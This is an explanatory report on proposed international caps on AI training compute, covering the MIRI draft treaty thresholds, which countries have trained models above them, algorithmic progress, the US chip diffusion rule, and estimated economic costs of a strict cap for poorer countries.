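# Which countries bear the costs of an overly strict AI compute cap?

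## What would a training-compute cap forbid, and how could it be set wrongly?

A training-compute cap is an upper limit on the total computation that anyone may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers and campaigners have proposed that governments agree on such a limit by treaty. They argue that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and that sufficiently capable models could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. No international cap was in force at the start of December 2026. Governments could set a cap so low that it stops developers from building useful, harmless models, or so high that it fails to prevent a catastrophe. People often claim that poorer countries would lose most from a cap that is too low, while everyone would share the danger of one that is too high. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what a cap would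 stop people from doing.

### Training, inference and FLOP

Current AI models consist largely of parameters, numbers that determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training uses computation to adjust those numbers. It usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of text or other data. Post-training is any later adjustment, for instance to make the model follow instructions or handle Swahili better. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, without changing the parameters. A cap on training compute does not restrict inference, so a country under a cap could keep using the models it already has. This is easiest to guarantee for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt them.

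A training-compute cap limits the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations, that computers perform to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS with a capital S, which measures hardware speed in operations per second.

Developers rarely publish the total, so outsiders usually estimate it with a rule of thumb:

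training compute ≈ 6 × N × T

Here N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Only active parameters count because many recent models use only some of their parameters on any given token. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, each token takes about 6 × 49 billion, or 2.94 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows at most about 3.4 trillion tokens. The developer could halve the active parameters and double the data, since the cap limits only their product.

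The rule works best for pre-training. It tends to undercount forms of post-training in which the model generates many trial answers and learns from the good ones, because generating them takes computation too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes a disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only pre-training or also post-training and inference.

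### The most detailed proposal

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligent AI from being built until someone knows how to do it safely, published a full draft treaty with commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over the code and give supervised access to the data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse. Runs below 10²² FLOP would not need permission.

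The limit is tighter for models that already exist. The draft treats all further training of them as post-training and bans it above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open-weight. They accept that no authority could stop people from using these models, and aim only to stop large modifications. By the rule of thumb, someone adapting an existing model with 49 billion active parameters to a national language could train it on about 34 billion tokens without telling anyone, and about 340 billion with permission.

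Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would also have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is a standard Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit fits the other thresholds because 16 H100s, well used, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored owner could therefore do small training runs, but a forbidden one would be very slow.

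Two further provisions affect which countries would bear the costs. The draft allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴, so the ban falls mainly on general-purpose models. An Executive Council can change the numerical limits, and its only initial members are the United States and China, each with a veto. Other countries would be offered some inducements to join a cap that those two had set, and countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips in any significant quantity.

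### Other levels, and where real models fall

Proposed thresholds differ by orders of magnitude. Scholefield and colleagues review several proposals from 2023 onwards. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP and reserve training above 10²⁴ for a multinational consortium. Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train above 10²³, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. PauseAI, a campaign group, sets its threshold at 10²⁵. The last column of the table applies the rule of thumb to the same 49-billion-parameter model.

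| Level (FLOP) | Proposal | Rule above the level | Tokens allowed below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | regulation begins | 3.4 billion |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | permission and monitoring | 34 billion |
| 10²³ | Bilge | joint international laboratory only | 340 billion |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | ban | 3.4 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI | development depends on safety evaluations | 34 trillion |
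| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge | ban | 85 trillion |

The European Union and the United States have both set compute thresholds that resemble a cap but don't forbid anything. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order under President Biden, no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

The 10²⁴ limit is low compared with the compute used to train recent models. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models released in 2025, one from each of the two frontier states. Both would have been illegal under the MIRI draft but comfortably legal under a ban at 10²⁵. The figures for closed models are outside estimates that the developers have not confirmed. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, is usually put at about 2 × 10²⁵, which would just fit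 under Bilge's outright ban. Estimates for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, go up to about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times the MIRI limit. A search up to early October found no compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how far the frontier now exceeds these limits.

### No government is negotiating one, as far as the news shows

The closest thing to a negotiation over a compute cap is the dialogue between the United States and China, which is about other AI issues. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November. The November agenda covered sharing methods for testing models and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China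 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was not yet working in mid-November. At the summit that followed, the two presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement recorded it. On the same trip, President Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Talks at the United Nations may have gone further without making the news, but an agreement that left out the United States and China, the two frontier states, would not limit much training compute.

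Proposals from the AI industry and the US Congress also avoid a compute limit. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called for legislation to slow frontier AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still regards a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Rather than limit computing power, he would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, but he gives no values for those thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Everything below about the costs of a cap is therefore inferred from proposals and from evidence gathered for other purposes.

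### The two errors

Suppose models become dangerous at some amount of training compute, L, and governments set the cap at K. If K is below L, the cap is overly strict and forbids the safe models between K and L. If K is above L, the cap is overly lax and permits the dangerous models between L and K.

Nobody knows L. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and they choose a low cap because they judge that one set too high would do enormous harm. That is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, but it depends on how they weigh that harm against the harm of a cap set too low. A country that would bear more of one and less of the other might weigh them differently.

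L is also probably not a single number. Compute is a proxy for capability, and the link between them is an observed regularity rather than a law. Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed chance, because he thinks it depends on how carefully developers train and test a model. If he is right, one model can be dangerous while another trained with the same compute is safe, and a single cap can make both errors at once, by banning a large model developed carefully while permitting a smaller one developed carelessly. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly. They settle for compute because no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, and testing is possible only once the model exists.

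An overly lax cap would be harder to correct than an overly strict one. Governments can raise a strict cap later, though they cannot recover the years spent without better models. Lowering a lax cap does nothing about a dangerous model that someone has already trained. Governments would then have to control inference as well, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much more invasive. If the model were open-weight, governments might not be able to control it at all.

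### Better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a cap fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would after one year allow capabilities that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the cap was set, and after three years those that took 2.7 × 10²⁵. In a little under six years it would allow the equivalent of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run.

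The danger level L falls at the same rate, if danger goes with capability. An overly strict cap therefore stays too strict only for a time:

years until the cap stops being too strict = ln(L₀ / K) / ln 3

where L₀ is the danger level on the day the treaty starts. A cap ten times too low catches up with the danger level after about two years, and one a hundred times too low after about four. From then on the same number is too lax. This makes the cost of strictness look more like delay than denial, provided that the cap really stays fixed and that the trend holds.

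Algorithmic progress is not guaranteed to continue at a steady pace. Some of it comes in jumps. In the same work, Ho and colleagues attribute a sevenfold compute saving, or about two years of ordinary progress, to a single invention, the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models). Progress could also slow, since the MIRI draft would restrict research on better algorithms to prevent such gains. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5, a cap set a hundred times too low would remain too strict for about eleven years instead of four.

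Governments could also move the cap. Miotti and Wasil want a review at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also cited in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, think one may be necessary every couple of months. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than its predecessors needed. Even if a regulator did this perfectly, it would preserve any error in the original cap. A cap that started a hundred times too low would stay a hundred times too low, and countries that wanted the models it blocked would have to wait for as long as the treaty lasted.

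### What there is to lose

A training-compute cap affects three things, and the people affected may differ for each. The first is the ability to train models above the cap, which matters a great deal to a country whose developers are near that limit and less to one with no prospect of reaching it. The second is the benefit of using better models. A farmer or a hospital gains from a better model wherever it was trained, so a strict cap can seriously harm a country that never had an AI industry. Because existing models stay legal, that loss is the difference between what they can do and what the forbidden models would have done, and it also depends on diffusion, the spread of the tools into use. The third is exposure to catastrophe, which a lax cap imposes on people whether or not they trained models, used them or had a say in setting the cap.

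## Which countries would lose the ability to train their own models?

Few countries have trained a model large enough to exceed any of the proposed caps. The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that estimates the training compute of published models. When a developer discloses enough, Epoch uses the rule of thumb above or multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran. Otherwise, it often estimates compute from a model's test scores, because models with similar scores tend to have used similar amounts. When Epoch tested this score-based method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

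The table gives one model for each country at each level, from the database *Compute-intensive models*, whose latest entries date from March 2025.

| Country | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Llama 3.1-70B (7.9 × 10²⁴) | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵) | Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) |
| China | DeepSeek-V3 (4.6 × 10²⁴) | Doubao-pro (2.5 × 10²⁵) | none |
| France | Mistral Small 3 (1.2 × 10²⁴) | Mistral Large 2 (2.1 × 10²⁵) | none |
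| United Kingdom, jointly with the US | Gemma 3 27B (2.3 × 10²⁴) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10²⁵) | none |
| Saudi Arabia | as next column | Aramco Metabrain (1.05 × 10²⁵) | none |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon-180B (3.8 × 10²⁴) | none | none |
| South Korea | EXAONE 3.5 32B (1.25 × 10²⁴) | none | none |
| Japan | PLaMo-100B (1.2 × 10²⁴) | none | none |

Apart from China, every country in the table is rich. The United Kingdom appears only because Google DeepMind, an American-owned company, has its headquarters in London. Some of the gaps have probably closed since March 2025, but a chart in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, by the writer Dror Poleg, still puts nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models in the United States and China, using data up to August 2026. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. By the developer's home country,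 26 are American (counting Google DeepMind's six), four Chinese, two French and one Saudi.

More countries might have crossed these levels without a cap. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. A cap could therefore prevent a country from training models that it has not yet tried to build.

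### National programmes

France has the strongest programme outside the two frontier states. Its leading developer, Mistral, passed 10²⁵ FLOP with two models in 2024. *Compute-intensive models* bases its estimate for the first, Mistral Large, on a reported cost of just under €20 million and a rental price of €1.90 an hour for each H100 chip. At the same price and efficiency, a 10²⁴ run would cost a little under €2 million, which many middle-income countries could afford, and a 10²⁶ run would cost about €180 million. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments.

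The Saudi entry is much weaker. It rests on a press report that the state oil company Aramco trained a 250-billion-parameter model on "seven trillion data points". If each data point is a token, the model barely passes 10²⁵. Aramco has not released the model, so outsiders can't check its quality either.

South Korea and Japan have passed 10²⁴ FLOP by small margins. LG reports using 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the 32-billion-parameter version of EXAONE 3.5 on 6.5 trillion tokens. With 5.2 trillion tokens, the model would have complied with the MIRI limit and probably been only slightly worse. A 10²⁴ cap would mostly deprive South Korea of future models.

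The database has no Indian model above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sarvam, a start-up that the Indian government supports with subsidised chips, released a 105-billion-parameter model in 2026. The company reports about 10 billion active parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, which by the rule of thumb gives roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, not far below the MIRI limit. Param-1, the first model from BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has 2.9 billion parameters. It would have needed about 57 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, three times what Alibaba used for Qwen2.5.

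### Who has the chips

The most recent counts of AI computing power group chips by owner, not location. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, but some of their chips are in other countries. Epoch AI's May 2025 count by location found about three quarters of the performance of known large clusters in the United States and 15% in China, but it covered only perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* counts models instead, and assigns each one to the country of its developers' institutions, wherever the chips were.

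China's share is especially hard to estimate because some of its chips arrive illegally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled in through Malaysia. It also estimates that Huawei, a legal domestic supplier, will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

A country can also train a large model on chips in another country. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon's cloud. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on taxing AI use, describes a "Compute North" of countries with priority access to advanced chips and legal authority over them, and a "Compute South" of countries that have to rent from the North. It takes the terms from a 2024 survey of cloud data centres by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues. But in that survey the South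 also hosts chips, though older ones better suited to inference than to training, and countries that host none form a "Compute Desert".

Under a training-compute cap, a host country would have inspectors in its data centres, but it could also see what foreigners were training there and refuse them access. A developer from a country that rents computing power abroad would need the host's cooperation as well as permission under the treaty. This is a disadvantage even for training runs well below the cap.

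### A frozen order or a chance to catch up

Some argue that a cap would preserve the lead of today's top AI companies. These companies would keep the models they have already trained, including closed ones that nobody else can copy, and could switch their chips from training to running models for customers. Their engineers would still know how to manage very large training runs. Newcomers could not legally train models on the same scale.

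The opposing argument is that a cap narrows the gap between countries, because it stops the leaders first and lets everyone below it keep growing. Scher and colleagues accept this when they list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped, another country would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. They want the limit to apply everywhere partly for that reason. Their treaty would therefore let other countries catch up to the cap, but not to the level the leaders had reached before it.

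How far apart those two points are depends on the level of the cap. Under a fixed cap K, a newcomer could match Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, only once algorithms had improved enough to make up the difference:

years until newcomers can match existing models = ln(5 × 10²⁶ / K) / ln a

where a is the factor by which better algorithms stretch the same compute each year. The table uses the historical factor of 3 and, in case the treaty slows research, a factor of 1.5.

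| Cap (FLOP) | Grok 4 relative to the cap | Years to match, a = 3 | Years to match, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 500 times | 5.7 | 15.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 50 times | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| 10²⁶ | 5 times | 1.5 | 4.0 |

This assumes that newcomers have algorithms as good as the leaders', which is generous to them. It also ignores any growth in frontier compute since Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. Each year of that growth before a treaty took effect would add about a year and a half to the third column.

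At a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the catch-up argument is mostly right. In the data, only American developers have passed that level. France could increase its training compute nearly fivefold before reaching the cap, which would take about a year at the frontier's pace, and China could increase its compute nearly threefold. South Korea could grow eightyfold, which would take just under three years at the same pace, though few countries could sustain it. Growth on that scale requires more hardware. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the increase in frontier training compute since 2018 to larger numbers of chips. The cap would allow South Korea to catch up, but someone would still have to supply and pay for the cluster.

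A cap at 10²⁵ FLOP would stop China, France and the United States from training larger models, while the Emirates, South Korea and Japan could still train models about three to eight times larger than their current ones. Their new models would match Mistral's in size but remain well behind the best existing American ones for several years.

The frozen-order argument is much stronger with a cap of 10²⁴. Every country in the first table would have to train smaller models than those it has already trained, and India would have almost no room left under the cap. A country starting from nothing could reach the cap for a few million euros, but its model would be far weaker than dozens that were already legal and often free to download. The country would gain independence and skills, but the models available to its people would improve little.

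If governments lowered the cap each year to cancel out better algorithms, newcomers would never match the leaders' existing models, however long the treaty lasted. Lowering the cap makes sense for safety, but it would remove the main way other countries could catch up under a strict cap. The leaders' advantage could still shrink somewhat, because their models would become outdated and the MIRI draft would forbid extensive retraining for everyone.

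### Countries that only adapt existing models

For most poorer countries, the ability to adapt an open-weight model matters more than the ability to train a large one from scratch. Singapore is rich, but its SEA-LION project shows what adapting a model involves. AI Singapore, a national programme, trained Meta's Llama 3.1-70B on another 200 billion tokens to make it better at Southeast Asian languages. *Compute-intensive models* puts the resulting model's total training compute at 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta had used 99% of that, and AI Singapore added about 8 × 10²² FLOP.

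Whether a cap would forbid this depends on whether it counts the compute used to train the base model. If it counted only new training, a 10²⁴ cap would allow SEA-LION twelve times as much compute as it used. If it also counted the base model, nobody could legally train Llama 3.1-70B any further. European regulators had to decide a similar question for the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI described discussions about exempting adapted models from separate regulation unless the changes significantly altered their risk.

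The MIRI draft avoids the problem by setting separate limits on further training, which would require permission above 10²² FLOP and be banned above 10²³ FLOP. The next table applies these limits to real projects.

| Adapted model | Developer's country | Base model | Added training (FLOP) | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Deep 32B | South Korea | EXAONE 3.5 (South Korea) | 7.0 × 10²¹ | no permission needed |
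| SEA-LION v3 8B | Singapore | Llama 3.1 (US) | 9.3 × 10²¹ | no permission needed |
| NVLM-D 72B | United States | Qwen2 (China) | 2.5 × 10²² | permission needed |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | Singapore | Llama 3.1 (US) | 8.1 × 10²² | permission needed |
| TigerBot-70B | China | Llama 2 (US) | at least 1.3 × 10²³ | forbidden |
| Code Llama-70B | United States | Llama 2 (US) | 4.2 × 10²³ | forbidden |

A modest national-language project would survive, though its managers might have to ask American and Chinese inspectors for approval. The projects that exceed the limit come from the United States and China.

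The limit on chips outside monitored facilities would mainly slow training down. AI Singapore trained its 8-billion-parameter version on 64 chips in just under six days. The same work would take about 23 days on 16 chips, the most an unmonitored owner could have. The 70-billion-parameter version took about four weeks, first on 64 chips and then on 128, and would take six and a half months on 16. A government that had a declared data centre, or could rent space in another, would avoid the delay. A university in a country with neither option would have to choose the smaller model.

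Even a cap that did not limit post-training would hurt countries that only adapt models. SEA-LION depends on Meta or another developer publishing a new base model every year or so. A ban at 10²⁴ would end the supply of larger ones, so SEA-LION's developers would have to keep adapting aging models.

### The US AI diffusion rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, is the closest a government has come to rationing AI computing power by country. It controlled exports of advanced chips but did not limit training runs. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and exempted open-weight models.

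The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, could import chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes could import practically none. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union.

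Each middle-tier country had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Its government could double that by signing a security agreement with the United States. Small orders, up to about 1,700 chips, did not count towards the quota. A company based in one of these countries could apply for a status that allowed it up to 320,000 chips over two years. Approved American cloud companies could also build there, but each could place no more than 7% of its total AI capacity in any one middle-tier country.

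These quotas were small beside American capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a single data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. But the quotas were loose compared with the MIRI draft. At the chip speed used in that draft's figures, a country that put 50,000 H100s in one cluster and used them for nothing else would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours and 10²⁶ in a little over three weeks. A single small order of 1,700 would reach 10²⁴ in about a week.

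Even so, companies and European officials objected strongly to the rule. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called it misguided. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Two European commissioners said the rule split the single market and that EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland's government protested at being placed in a lower tier than Germany and France. Most of these objectors had data centres to build or chips to sell, so their complaints are poor evidence of what the poorest countries wanted.

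The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would burden American firms and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. That week, President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the Emirates and announced agreements that would bring large numbers of American chips to both.

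The diffusion rule fits the frozen-order argument better than a training-compute cap does, because the rule restricted India while leaving the United States free to grow, whereas a cap would set the same limit for both. The MIRI draft would still keep a tier system for chips. It would let members have them in monitored facilities, and it would treat a country that refused to join much as the diffusion rule treated Russia.

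## How much would poorer countries lose if stronger models came later?

For most poorer countries, losing the right to train large models would matter less than losing access to better models that others would have built. The available studies estimate what AI in general might add to incomes. None models a training-compute cap, so estimating the cost of delay requires extra assumptions.

### Expected gains by country group

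People's jobs give a rough idea of who would gain from stronger models. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) scores jobs in 137 countries by how much of the work generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) could do. It predicts that AI will more often replace workers in jobs with high scores and make workers more productive in jobs with medium scores. In low- and middle-income countries, 4.5% of jobs have high scores and 16.2% have medium ones. In high-income countries, the shares are 14.2% and 18.7%, according to the report's press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026).

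On these figures, poorer countries face much less risk from automation than richer ones and could gain almost as much from better tools. But the scores describe tasks and don't account for whether workers have electricity or a computer. Workers in jobs that AI might automate are often already online, while those it could help often lack reliable internet access, according to a World Bank and International Labour Organization background study reported in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

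Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to allow for such differences. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, start from a benchmark gain in productivity and scale it for each group of countries:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access

Exposure is the share of workers in occupations that overlap strongly with what AI can do. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Nigeria scores 0.34 on it and the United States 0.77. Access equals 1 when a country can freely obtain chips, data and models, and the main scenarios assume that every country can. The economists then put these productivity gains into a model of the world economy in which firms respond by investing more and countries trade.

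The benchmark is the weakest part, because economists' estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's median estimate is 6.8%. Cerutti and colleagues modeled a low case, with a 1.5% gain for the United States, and a high case, with a 4.3% gain. The table shows the resulting increase in GDP after ten years, with the difference between the two cases in the last column.

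| Country group | Low case | High case | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% | 3.6 |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% | 3.1 |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% | 2.9 |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.3 |
| Emerging economies, mainly Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.1 |
| Emerging economies, mainly Asia, including India | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 |
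| Eight low-income economies, including Bangladesh and Nigeria | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1.8 |
| Rest of the world, mostly low-income | 0.7% | 2.2% | 1.5 |

The difference between the two cases gives a crude estimate of a strict cap's effect. A cap would lower the benchmark, which in this model would shrink every group's gain by roughly the same proportion, here about two thirds. As a share of GDP, the United States would lose twice as much as the low-income group, because it had twice as much to gain.

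That ranking follows almost directly from the assumptions. If productivity gains rise in proportion to exposure and preparedness, a badly prepared country with many farmers can't rank near the top. One could argue the opposite, that expert advice is worth most where experts are scarcest, but the model doesn't allow for that. Cerutti and colleagues call their results suggestive scenarios, which seems right.

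In another scenario, access falls by half in low-income and emerging economies other than China. Those countries' GDP gains drop by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of the low-income group. The emerging economies lose more than the low-income ones because they were better placed to use the technology. This scenario is more like a chip export rule, or the MIRI draft's treatment of countries that refuse to join, than a cap that applies to everyone.

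Other institutions also expect poorer countries to gain less from AI. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, points to the small share of knowledge-intensive services in their economies. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, from the Bank for International Settlements, also cites their weaker preparation for AI. Both use much the same inputs as the IMF, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate measurements of the gains would be.

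The gains are larger in the World Bank's most optimistic scenario. AI would raise potential growth (the fastest growth an economy can sustain without rising inflation) from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. After ten years, developing countries would be about 8% richer than otherwise, and advanced economies about 26% richer. The gain for developing countries falls well short of the claim in the Bank's press release that AI could let them do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

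All of these figures depend on an assumption about whether AI keeps improving, which matters for a cap. Most American studies treat AI as a one-time boost that unfolds over about ten years, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). Forecasts near the top of the range, around one percentage point of extra productivity growth a year, assume that AI keeps improving. The more someone believes those forecasts, the more they should expect a strict cap to cost rich and poor countries alike, while someone who agrees with Acemoglu should expect it to cost very little.

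### What field trials have found

Trials in poorer countries show more concretely what people get from AI. The World Bank summarises several, and its review of growth adds the Philippine example.

| Country | Tool | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message | randomised trial; two half-hour sessions a week for eight months | about a year of extra learning, for about $5 a student |
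| Kenya | PROMPTS, which answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers | randomised trial in 40 health facilities | women knew more and sought care more often |
| Kenya | business adviser on WhatsApp | use by small-business owners | only businesses that were already doing well benefited |
| Philippines | AI assistance for customer-support agents | output of agents with access | productivity rose by 15% on average |
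| Nigeria | tool to support medical decisions | review of its recommendations | it recommended more laboratory tests than were appropriate |
| Bangladesh | software that finds poor households from mobile phone data | comparison with traditional methods | less accurate than the traditional methods |

The Ghanaian result is remarkable if it holds up elsewhere. Rori combines scripted lessons with a large model that runs in a distant data centre, so a student needs only a basic phone and a weak signal. PROMPTS generates its answers with a smaller Swahili model, UlizaLlama, which the non-profit Jacaranda Health adapted from Meta's open-weight Llama and can run on its own server. More than three million people have enrolled in PROMPTS.

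A cap would not have prevented any of these results, since every tool in the table runs on models that already exist. A strict cap could still prevent improvements, and the less successful cases suggest which problems a stronger model might solve. In Kenya, strong and weak firms had access to the same business adviser, but owners of strong firms were better at choosing which advice to follow and carrying it out. A more capable model might give weaker owners fewer bad ideas to choose from. It might also widen the gap between strong and weak firms if using it well takes as much judgement as before.

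The Nigerian tool seems to have had a different problem. Its recommendations reflected medical practice in rich countries, where laboratory tests are easier to get. Local clinical data and guidelines would probably fix this, and a developer could add them to an existing model. The failure in Bangladesh is even weaker evidence about training compute, because the phone records may not have contained enough information about who was poor.

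The evidence for success also warrants some caution, partly because Jacaranda Health helped produce the evidence on PROMPTS. The developer of another tool, which screens people for tuberculosis by the sound of their cough, reports that it catches nine in ten cases, but that figure doesn't show how many healthy people the tool sends for tests. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure effects on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

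Trials also take so long that the model tested is usually out of date by publication. Good results therefore show that older models can be useful in poor places, but not how much more future models would help. That makes it easy to underestimate what these places would lose under a strict cap.

### Which gains need a model above the cap

The argument that poorer countries can do without stronger models depends largely on how good small models have become. The World Bank reports that the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022, but only 3.8 billion by 2024. A model of that smaller size can run on a phone without an internet connection. Over the same period, the price of a fixed amount of output at that level of capability fell from about $20 to a few cents.

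Even the MIRI draft's limit would allow such models. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a developer could train a 3.8-billion-parameter model on about 44 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, before reaching 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would need permission to train it on more than about 440 billion tokens, but could keep improving small models for years.

For narrow tasks, small models sometimes beat large ones. A small model adapted for the task detected hate speech on Nigerian Twitter better than a much bigger one. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnoses diseased crop leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers do. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI.

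Gill's claim is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Bank mostly argues that these countries don't need to *build* frontier models. *The AI challenge*, an Indian Express article by two Bank officials, likewise advises India to apply AI to practical problems rather than try to win the race to the frontier. That is sensible advice for a finance minister with a small budget, but it leaves open whether India would be worse off if nobody built the next generation of models.

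Small models also depend on large ones. Developers usually make a small general-purpose model by adapting or compressing a bigger one, and the World Bank expects small models to keep getting better as the frontier advances. If a cap stopped that advance, developers could still use existing large models to improve small ones, but those improvements would presumably run short eventually, and progress in small models would then slow too.

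A similar lag affects countries that use open-weight models. Under a cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, open-weight developers could keep improving their models for a while, because the largest known training runs above that level produced closed American models. A clinic that used only free models might notice no effect until open models also reached the cap. Under a cap at 10²⁴ there would be no such lag, since DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B already exceed it. The lag may be shrinking anyway, as the World Bank finds that the open share of newly released notable models has fallen steadily since 2020.

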